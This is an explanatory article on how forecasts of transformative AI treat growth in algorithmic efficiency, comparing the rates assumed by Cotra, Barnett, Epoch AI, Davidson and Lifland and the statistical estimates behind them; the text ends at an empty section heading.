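# Algorithmic efficiency growth in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

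## How algorithmic efficiency enters a compute-based forecast

A compute-based forecast estimates when AI developers will have enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used the computation done by brains and by evolution to estimate how much computation AI training might need.

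The same amount of computing achieves more each year because researchers find better ways to train models. Compute-based forecasts have to account for this, and forecasters do so by treating better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The rate of improvement they choose greatly affects the result. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) found that the assumptions about spending and chip prices in Cotra's report were fairly close to what happened. Alexander thinks the forecast date was about twenty years too late, mostly because Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve slowly.

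### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For language models, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

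Compute is useful to forecasters because performance depends on it in a regular way. The usual measure is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

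L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The A term is the loss added by using a finite number of parameters, and the B term is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion as their compute budget grows.

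DeepMind's fitted values were inaccurate because the fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. These values imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which DeepMind had in fact trained Chinchilla. With them, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, and about 1.92 with ten times the compute, divided evenly between parameters and data. Scaling can't reduce the loss below 1.82, and the tenfold increase removes a third of the loss above that level.

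Forecasters often extend a scaling law several orders of magnitude beyond the largest model anyone has trained, though no theorem guarantees that the curve continues. Its slope differs between experimental settings, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model.

### Effective compute

If researchers discover a better architecture or a better way of filtering training data, a model can reach the same performance with less compute. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the whole line moves to the left, and the distance it moves is the efficiency gain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), defines effective compute in the usual way, as training compute multiplied by this gain.

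Two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown, presented an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the network that had set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. They then multiplied the growth in training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, and algorithms had become about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. The result is an estimate of how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018, given more parameters, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody could run that experiment, and Hernandez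 and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

An amount of effective compute means little without a reference year. If a task takes 10^30 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and algorithms have since become 100 times as efficient, the task now takes 10^28 actual FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

Epoch AI's 2023 interactive forecasting model begins with a compute requirement. To estimate it, Epoch's researchers ask how many tokens a judge would have to read to reliably tell a model's output from a human expert's on a task such as writing a scientific paper. The scaling law links this number to compute, because the judge needs more text as the model's loss approaches the irreducible loss E. The resulting estimate is a rough upper bound. Developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating people, so the researchers shift their estimates downward.

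Matthew Barnett used the same approach in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) and estimated the requirement at around 10^32 FLOP "using 2023 algorithms", with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. He dates the arrival of transformative AI to the first year in which world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or in which fewer than a billion humans remain alive.

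The next step is to project supply. In Epoch's model, spending on the largest training run grows until it nears a ceiling, which is a share of world output. Chips deliver more operations per dollar each year. Multiplying the two gives physical compute, and multiplying again by the gain from algorithms gives effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency grows exponentially at first and then levels off near a limit of its own. Transformative AI counts as achievable in year t when

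A_t × I_t × F_t > T

where A_t is the algorithmic multiplier, I_t the dollars invested, F_t the FLOP per dollar and T the requirement.

Nobody knows most of these quantities well, so the researchers run the calculation many times, each time drawing new values from probability distributions. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute passes the requirement by that year. If 400 runs out of 1,000 pass it by 2035, the forecast for 2035 is 40%.

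Cotra measured the supply of compute in physical operations and lowered the compute requirement as algorithms improved. Holding the requirement fixed and counting the same improvement as growth in effective compute gives the same date.

### Rates, and a gap of six orders of magnitude

Researchers state the speed of algorithmic progress as a halving time, as a yearly multiple or in OOM per year. OOM are the easiest to work with, because growth in compute and growth in efficiency then simply add. A halving time of h months means 12/h halvings a year, each worth log10(2) = 0.301 OOM, so

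OOM per year = 3.61 / h

Forecasters most often quote a halving time of about eight months, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023.

If the sufficient training run needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest run, the compute gap is 6 OOM. (Barnett's central requirement and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 imply a gap of 6.7 OOM in 2023.) Epoch found that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and the midpoint of 4.5 is 0.653 OOM a year. At that rate, the gap closes in 6 / (0.653 + 0.452), or about 5.4 years, with an eight-month halving time, and in 6 / (0.653 + 0.226), or about 6.8 years, with a 16-month halving time.

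| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | OOM per year | Years to close a 6 OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8× | 0.45 | 5.4 |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 0.23 | 6.8 |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| No progress | 1× | 0 | 9.2 |

Halving the rate of algorithmic progress lengthens the wait by only 1.4 years, because physical compute accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute. The result is not very sensitive to the growth rate of physical compute either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. With that figure, the wait is 5.2 years at the full rate of algorithmic progress and 6.5 years at half that rate.

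At the eight-month rate, each additional OOM in the gap delays the date by about 0.9 years. Barnett's standard deviation of 3 OOM in the compute requirement therefore shifts the date by 2.7 years, roughly twice the delay from halving the algorithmic rate.

The rate of algorithmic progress still affects the chance of transformative AI within a fixed period. Over ten years, effective compute grows by 11.0 OOM with the eight-month halving time and by 8.8 OOM with the 16-month one. Simulation runs with a gap between those two values close it in time only at the faster rate, while all other runs have the same outcome at either rate. The slower rate therefore lowers the probability by the share of runs in that range, which depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a gap of that size is.

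### Which efficiency the forecast needs

A halving time is useful in a compute-based forecast only if it measures how quickly the compute needed to train new and more capable systems falls, but several published figures measure something else.

Efficiency gains in training are sometimes confused with gains in inference, which means running a trained model. Cheaper inference lowers prices and lets more people use a system, but doesn't change the cost of creating it. Hernandez and Brown measured training because they cared more about which systems could be produced. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months agree only by accident. Two of them concern training and the other concerns inference. Byrnes attributes most of the inference gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs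 of a larger one.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training is what developers do next, such as fine-tuning the model on chosen tasks or teaching it to use tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. They estimated how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match the performance of a model with the technique, then divided that by the compute actually used. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to call a calculator and a search engine. It outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20, while the fine-tuning used only about 0.1%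 as much compute as the original training.

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, though Davidson and colleagues relied on other teams' published results and put little trust in any single figure. The eight-month estimate leaves out post-training altogether, which is a reason to think it understates the total rate of progress. It does include gains from better training data, because Ho and colleagues could not separate these from gains due to better use of the same data.

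The most important distinction for a forecast is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had. Frontier progress raises what the largest training runs can achieve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes both kinds of comparison, with some later models matching an old capability using less compute and others doing better with the same compute. A forecast of the first transformative system depends on frontier progress, but most of the evidence is about catch-up progress and could overstate or understate progress at the frontier.

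Distillation makes catch-up progress look too fast. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the earlier language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. This was possible only because BERT already existed, and distillation cannot produce a capability that no model has yet. This is one reason for caution with very high estimates, such as the 16-fold to 60-fold yearly gains in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

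Hernandez and Brown worried about the opposite error. They suspected that the largest reductions in required compute come before a capability first appears. Scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that played Atari games, to the level of the Go-playing program AlphaGo might have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. A study that measures progress only from AlphaGo onward would miss that reduction.

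### One multiplier for every scale and capability

The calculation assumes that the algorithmic multiplier depends only on the date. It would then be the same for small and very large training runs, and for arithmetic and scientific research. On a graph of capability against compute, the lines for older and newer algorithms would be parallel.

Training experiments can test whether the multiplier is the same at every scale, and the first results suggest it is not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the historical gain came from changes that help more as compute grows. If this holds, the rate of efficiency growth depends partly on how fast developers scale up compute, and forecasters can no longer project compute and algorithms separately.

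It is hard to tell whether algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate for every capability, because no benchmark for transformative AI exists. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have. On many other language benchmarks, it gave no benefit. Barnett similarly pointed out that some of the measured progress in image recognition may come from tricks that work only on the benchmark used, so a narrow test would overstate general progress. Epoch's 2023 model allows for this by multiplying the measured rate by a factor for transfer to other domains, with values taken from a poll of Epoch's own staff.

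## The rates that published forecasting models assume

Published forecasts start from rates of algorithmic progress between 0.09 OOM a year (a halving time of three and a half years) and 0.80 OOM a year (a halving time of four and a half months). To model the eventual slowdown, some forecasters cap the total gain in efficiency, while others make the rate depend on how fast research effort grows.

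### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Ajeya Cotra used six "anchors", each a guess at how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors start from the brain's processing power and differ in horizon length, roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The genome anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

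Cotra gave each anchor its own halving time and its own limit on how far algorithms could lower the requirement from its 2020 level. The weights below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report. They add up to 90% because she assigned the other 10% to the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

| Anchor | Weight | Halving time | OOM per year | Ceiling | Ceiling reached at full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
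| Lifetime | 5% | 3.5 years | 0.09 | 2 OOM | 2043 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 3 years | 0.10 | 2 OOM | 2040 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 years | 0.10 | 3 OOM | 2050 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 2 years | 0.15 | 3 OOM | 2040 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 2 years | 0.15 | 4 OOM | 2047 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2 years | 0.15 | 5 OOM | 2053 |

The dates in the last column assume that efficiency grows at the full rate from 2020 until it hits the ceiling. None falls before 2040, so the ceilings have little effect on a forecast for the mid-2030s, and efficiency's contribution to that forecast depends almost entirely on the halving times.

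Cotra had three sources for those halving times. The first was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. The second was commercial software for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem. Between 1996 and 2017, the time this software took to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. The third was Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six domains. Cotra had not examined it in detail and relied on the researcher Paul Christiano, who read it as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

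Cotra then lengthened the measured halving times. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute collected her reasons in their comparison of her inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on the narrow benchmarks in these studies, but nobody can work directly on a transformative model, so progress has to come through substitutes such as better image classifiers. Halving the requirement might also take advances on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She set the ceilings by similar judgment, reasoning that there should be less room to reduce the requirement if it is already low, as the lifetime anchor implies.

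Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts Cotra's assumed efficiency growth at about 30% a year (0.11 OOM) and Epoch's later figure at 200% (0.48 OOM). Cotra started from a 16-month halving time, or 0.23 OOM a year, and her cautious reduction of that rate explains only about a third of the gap. The rest comes from the image-classification data behind the halving time. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found the simple improvements for matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task, while many remained at the frontier. That may be right, but Epoch's figure is close to the eight-month halving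 time for language models, which also measures catch-up progress rather than progress at the frontier.

### Barnett's nine-month halving time

Matthew Barnett's 2023 framework for Epoch AI cites a much faster rate, also from image recognition. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had estimated that the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, halved about every nine months (0.40 OOM a year), with wide uncertainty. Barnett put the probability of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%.

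He also asked where algorithmic progress comes from. In several fields, including chess engines and programs for solving logic problems, better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware. This would be an odd coincidence if progress came purely from theoretical insight, but less odd if some algorithms only become useful once hardware is fast enough, or if researchers need a lot of compute to test new ideas. In both cases hardware growth drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute growth would eventually slow algorithmic progress too. Barnett held this view only tentatively and didn't estimate how much the rate would fall.

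### Epoch's Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model is usually called the Direct Approach model. Epoch AI published its equations, so it is possible to work out what each assumption does. For algorithmic progress, every simulation run draws three numbers:

- a base rate R, in OOM a year, from Normal(0.550, 0.156)
- a transfer factor T from Lognormal(−0.410, 0.488)
- a ceiling a, in OOM, from Lognormal(1.65, 0.656)

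The rate for that run is r = R × T, where R is the base rate and T is the transfer factor. The base rate is extrapolated from computer vision. The transfer factor and the ceiling both come from a poll of Epoch's staff.

The logarithm of a lognormal quantity is normally distributed, so the quantity's median is e raised to the first number in the brackets. The median transfer factor is e^−0.410, or 0.66, and the median ceiling is e^1.65, or about 5.2 OOM. Multiplying the median base rate by the median transfer factor gives a typical rate of about 0.37 OOM a year, a halving time of about ten months. Roughly 80% of runs fall between 0.17 and 0.7 OOM a year.

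About four-fifths of the transfer factors are below 1, so Epoch's staff mostly expected slower progress on transformative models than on images. The median discount of a third happens to match the one Cotra applied when she lengthened the halving time from 16 months to two years. Neither discount comes from a measurement. If Alexander is right that progress is faster on hard tasks, both adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

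Epoch's documentation also contains two different base rates. The main text cites Erdil and Besiroglu's computer-vision estimate as 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. The appendix uses a normal distribution centred on 0.55, with an 80% interval from 0.35 to 0.75. That interval comes from an earlier staff poll, which Epoch replaced with the computer-vision estimate in July 2023. The appendix's distribution for growth in spending also matches values that Epoch replaced that October, so the appendix probably describes an older version of the model than the one that produced the published results. With a base rate of 0.4, the typical rate drops to 0.27 OOM a year, a halving time of 13 to 14 months.

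On the requirement side, the model uses DeepMind's original scaling-law fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. Epoch's researchers also guessed how many more tokens a human judge needs than an ideal statistical observer would. Their median guess was 53 times as many, which they called perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. They then made low requirements less likely because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. On the supply side, spending on one training run levels off at a share of world output that most likely lies between 0.0137% and 1.46%. AI-specific chips can improve performance at most 250-fold.

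With its default settings, the model gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median date is 2029, the 10th percentile is 2025 and the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch's researchers presented these figures as what careful extrapolation would predict, not as their overall view. Anyone using the model now has to discard the runs that reach the requirement by 2025, about a tenth of the total, which lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2030 to 52% at most.

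### What the ceiling does

The model calculates the algorithmic multiplier in year t as

A_t = κ(10^(r(t − 2022)), 10^a), where κ(v, l) = l(1 − e^(−v/l))

Here v is the multiplier that constant exponential growth would produce, and l is the largest possible multiplier. κ is almost equal to v while v is small compared with l, then levels off near l as v grows much larger than l.

The slowdown is abrupt because Epoch applied the function to the multiplier itself rather than to its logarithm. If x stands for v/l, efficiency grows at x/(e^x − 1) of its full rate. When the constant-growth curve is one OOM below the ceiling, x is 0.1 and efficiency still grows at 95% of its full rate. The rate falls to 58% where the curve crosses the ceiling, and to below 0.1% one OOM beyond that. A typical run covers an OOM in 2.7 years, so almost all of the slowdown happens within five or six years.

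The next table shows a run at the typical rate of 0.37 OOM a year, first with the median ceiling of 5.2 OOM and then with the 10th-percentile ceiling of 2.2 OOM. "Speed" is the growth rate as a share of the full rate.

| Year | Gain since 2022, median ceiling | Speed | Gain since 2022, low ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 OOM | 100% | 1.4 OOM | 92% |
| 2028 | 2.2 OOM | 100% | 2.0 OOM | 62% |
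| 2030 | 2.9 OOM | 100% | 2.2 OOM | 4% |
| 2033 | 4.0 OOM | 97% | 2.2 OOM | 0% |
| 2036 | 4.9 OOM | 65% | 2.2 OOM | 0% |
| 2039 | 5.2 OOM | 0% | 2.2 OOM | 0% |

The constant-growth curve reaches the median ceiling around 2036, when the run with that ceiling is only about 0.2 OOM behind one with no ceiling. The curve reaches the low ceiling around 2028, and by 2036 the run with the low ceiling is 2.7 OOM behind the one with the median ceiling. At the typical rate, only about a fifth of the possible ceilings are low enough to be reached by 2030. If the base rate is 0.4, a typical run doesn't reach the median ceiling until about 2042.

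The ceiling affects the later part of the distribution more. The probability rises by only six percentage points between 2050 and 2100, because by then most runs have used up their algorithmic gains and spending can grow only as fast as the world economy.

Someone who thinks that algorithmic progress is already slowing a little each year has to make r itself decline over time. Choosing a somewhat lower ceiling of this kind wouldn't capture the slowdown, because growth would stay near full speed for years and then stop abruptly.

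### Davidson's model and GATE

In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the rate of software progress depends on research effort. Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, an economic model in which progress becomes harder as it accumulates. He kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but forecast a more demanding milestone, AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

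Davidson noted that most measurements in particular domains showed algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years. For the algorithms that would train general AI, he followed Cotra in assuming a slower doubling time of 2.5 years (0.12 OOM a year). Elsewhere in the report, he wrote that software was already doubling roughly once a year (0.30 OOM a year). He called the slower assumption conservative and estimated that a more aggressive one would bring the milestone forward by two to five years.

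Davidson then compared this history with an estimate of growth in research spending, which he called "shaky", and inferred that every doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He expected cumulative spending to grow by 25% a year once investors and governments "wake up" to the economic value of AI. Efficiency would then grow by 1.25 × 25%, or 31%, a year (0.14 OOM) and double every 2.2 years. This is only slightly faster than the historical rate he had assumed.

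The slowdown follows from the same relation. If growth in cumulative spending fell to 10% a year, efficiency would grow by 12.5% a year and take five and a half years to double. This could happen even while research spending was still rising, if it rose more slowly than before. In Davidson's full simulation, AI systems that take over parts of the research counteract the slowdown by speeding up progress.

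His median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he reported for Cotra's model. He attributed about six years of the change to help from AI systems that fall short of the milestone and about two years to faster growth in spending on training. The rate of algorithmic progress he assumed was nearly as slow as Cotra's and did little to bring the date forward.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation and the economy affect each other, calculates the growth of research spending, which Davidson had forecast himself. An imaginary planner divides the economy's resources between consumption, chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software to maximize the total value of consumption over time. Spending on software research raises algorithmic efficiency. The resulting increase in effective compute automates more work, and the larger economy can then spend more on research.

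*GATE* has no single rate of algorithmic progress to compare with the others, because the rate depends on the returns to research, which the user can change, and on how much the planner invests. One optional setting makes the planner ignore part of the wider benefit of research, which leads to underinvestment and slower progress. Another makes the planner uncertain how much automation a given amount of compute will produce, which may also reduce investment. Epoch's researchers acknowledged that they had treated algorithmic progress as one-dimensional and left out how improvements vary with the scale of training. They also didn't model the supply or quality of data.

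### Lifland's estimate and the AI Futures Model

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a much higher rate in rough notes from May 2025, estimating that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 6.3 a year (0.80 OOM a year, or a halving time of four and a half months). Physical compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, so algorithms accounted for 55% of the total growth by his estimate.

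Lifland first combined several comparisons of language models, some at fixed performance and some at fixed compute, into a rough estimate of fourfold growth a year, or 0.60 orders of magnitude (OOM). He tried to exclude distillation because he was forecasting frontier models. He then raised the rate to 0.80 OOM a year to include improvements whose benefit grows with the scale of training, though he was highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment. Anson Ho and Ryan Greenblatt, whom he cited, gave overall estimates equivalent to about 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 OOM.

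He expected growth in the human contribution to slow. He guessed that the research workforce at frontier companies, adjusted for quality, was growing by 50% a year. He assumed this rate would fall to 10% over a few years, starting in 2028, because the companies would reach limits on investment. He also assumed that growth in training compute would fall from 4.5-fold a year to 1.55-fold by 2031.

If annual growth in the workforce fell from 50% to 10% and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, Lifland's 0.80 OOM a year would become about 0.19. The decline would be gradual if progress follows cumulative research, as in Davidson's model, because the accumulated total responds slowly to a change in hiring. Even if workforce growth fell overnight, the rate would still be about 0.44 OOM a year three years later. A forecast for the mid-2030s would therefore contain several years at close to the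 full rate, followed by a slow decline. This calculation leaves out any research done by AI systems.

Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues built these ideas into a larger simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They estimate the effective compute requirement from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, rather than from a comparison between AI training and the brain. Their first milestone, an "Automated Coder" that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, is well short of transformative AI as defined here.

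In this model, software progress depends on coding labour, compute for experiments and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Progress slows because new ideas take more and more research effort to find, and because the inputs grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chips, energy, money and recruitment. Automated research counteracts both effects, and in most of the simulations software contributes more than half of the progress towards general AI.

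Lifland moved his own median later than the model's, from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because he thought a shortage of good data could hold development back. The model implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms.

The group has revised its forecasts twice in 2026. In the first update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They had added newly tested models and a revised version of METR's task measurements, and they now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster. The second update moved the dates slightly earlier again. These changes mostly reflect how quickly AI systems are improving overall, so they are weak evidence of how much of the improvement comes from algorithms.

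METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the model, which makes this gap in the evidence easier to see. The parameter for diminishing returns to software research was one of the two that delayed automation the most when set high. METR's researchers named the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, they projected that software efficiency would increase between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035, an average of 0.33 to 0.89 OOM a year from the start of 2026.

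### The assumptions side by side

The older forecasts share much of their evidence. Cotra relied heavily on image classifiers, and Davidson followed her. Barnett and the Direct Approach model both used Erdil and Besiroglu's work on ImageNet. Agreement among these forecasts is therefore weak support for any particular rate. Lifland drew on language models and arrived at a rate more than six times Davidson's. Over ten years, Lifland's rate would produce a gain of 8.0 OOM if it stayed constant, compared with 1.2 OOM for Davidson's.

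| Model | Rate in OOM per year | Source of the rate | Form of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 0.09 to 0.15, depending on the anchor | Image classifiers and optimisation software, adjusted downwards by judgment | Ceiling of 2 to 5 OOM |
| Barnett, 2023 | 0.40 | ImageNet | No figure; may follow growth in compute |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | About 0.37 (0.27 with the base rate in the main text) | Computer vision, multiplied by a transfer factor from a staff poll | Abrupt, at a median ceiling of 5.2 OOM |
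| Davidson, 2023 | 0.12, rising to 0.14 before automation | Cotra's conservative assumption and a fit to research spending | Falls when cumulative research grows more slowly |
| *GATE*, 2025 | No fixed rate | Returns to research and the planner's investment | Falls when research investment grows more slowly |
| Lifland, May 2025 | 0.80 | Comparisons of language models, raised by a third for scale | Growth in research labour falls from 50% to 10% a year after 2028 |
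| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | No fixed rate | Research labour, experiment compute and research taste | Ideas become harder to find and inputs grow more slowly |

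## Statistical estimates from past language models

Ho and colleagues estimated the eight-month halving time with a method from an earlier study of image classifiers, which was also the source of Barnett's nine-month figure. Neither Ho's team nor the earlier one could vary algorithms and compute separately, so both had to infer what better algorithms contributed by comparing models that also differed in size, training data and date.

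### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown trained image classifiers themselves, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet, defined as including the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times fewer operations in total.

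Small decisions about training affected the result. AlexNet came within 0.4% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time 17 or 18 months instead of 16. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much a model adjusts its parameters at each stage of training. This often made the newer models look two to four times more efficient without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

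The halving time depended more on the task than on the accuracy target. The compute needed to match the 2015 model ResNet-50 on ImageNet halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet's lower accuracy. In machine translation, the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. The authors found even faster gains in the games Go and Dota 2, but those gains covered a year or less and were mostly the work of a single research group.

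Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to measuring progress at a single level of performance. They estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy (counting only the model's first guess) halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves about every three weeks. Early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so nearly all the improvement at that level looks algorithmic.

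They therefore fitted one formula to the published results of many classifiers, building on a dataset of 124 models. In the formula, accuracy rises with an effective compute budget and an effective data budget. The compute budget is

C = α_1 + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

If α_year is large compared with α_compute, a year improves accuracy as much as a large increase in compute. The halving time in years is ln 2 × α_compute / α_year. The fitted values, 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, give about 8 months. The average estimate across many resampled versions of the dataset was 8.95 months, or 0.40 OOM a year. The 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 25.4 months (0.14 to 1.0 OOM a year), which includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

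Much of the gap between Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate and Hernandez and Brown's slower one remains unexplained. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the gap arose partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but that can't be the main reason, because their own halving time for a target close to AlexNet's accuracy is still under eight months. They also pointed out that rerunning old models with modern software libraries gives those models the benefit of later improvements. This should have little effect on Hernandez and Brown's estimate, because they counted operations, and faster libraries mostly let a chip finish the same operations sooner.

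### The language-model formula

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, including 25 models they tested themselves. About 231 had all the information the analysis needed. They kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more. They also excluded distilled models, which are one of the main reasons catch-up progress can look too fast.

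They measured performance on three standard collections of text. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 come from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank is an older collection. For each model, they took the published perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They then added the calendar date to the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

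As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The exponents α and β are now called α_param and β_data, and A and B have separate values for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss E to zero in their main analysis because they could not estimate it well from their data.

The new symbols are Y, the model's publication date in years; Y0, a reference date; and α_year and β_year, which determine how fast each term shrinks over time when N and D stay the same.

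Algorithmic progress is whatever α_year and β_year pick up. A model published a year later has the same data term as if its training set had been e^(β_year/β_data) times as large. The time in which effective data doubles is therefore

T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

and the time in which effective parameters double is

T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling time of effective compute, T_C, satisfies 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. The compute needed to reach a fixed performance halves in the same time.

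In the March 2024 preprint, the fitted values were 0.068 for α_param, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β_data and 0.036 for β_year. The natural logarithm of effective parameters therefore grows by 0.004/0.068, or 0.06, a year, and that of effective data by 0.036/0.040, or 0.90. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by 2.6 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.7 months. The published halving time is 8.4 months because it is the median over resampled versions of the dataset.

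Almost all of the progress in this calculation comes from the data term. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI describes this as weak evidence that better training data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes made most of the gain come from the parameter term instead. Neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero by itself. When one is high in a resampled dataset, the other tends to be low, so the data constrain the combined rate much better than either part.

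To choose the formula, the team compared about 90 versions using leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each version to all the models except one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The version they preferred explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version predicted slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each benchmark.

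If α_param and β_data change over time, the gain from better algorithms varies with scale. The versions that allow this did nearly as well, explaining 88% to 91%. The published results of past models are too noisy to show which kind of formula is right.

### Two published intervals

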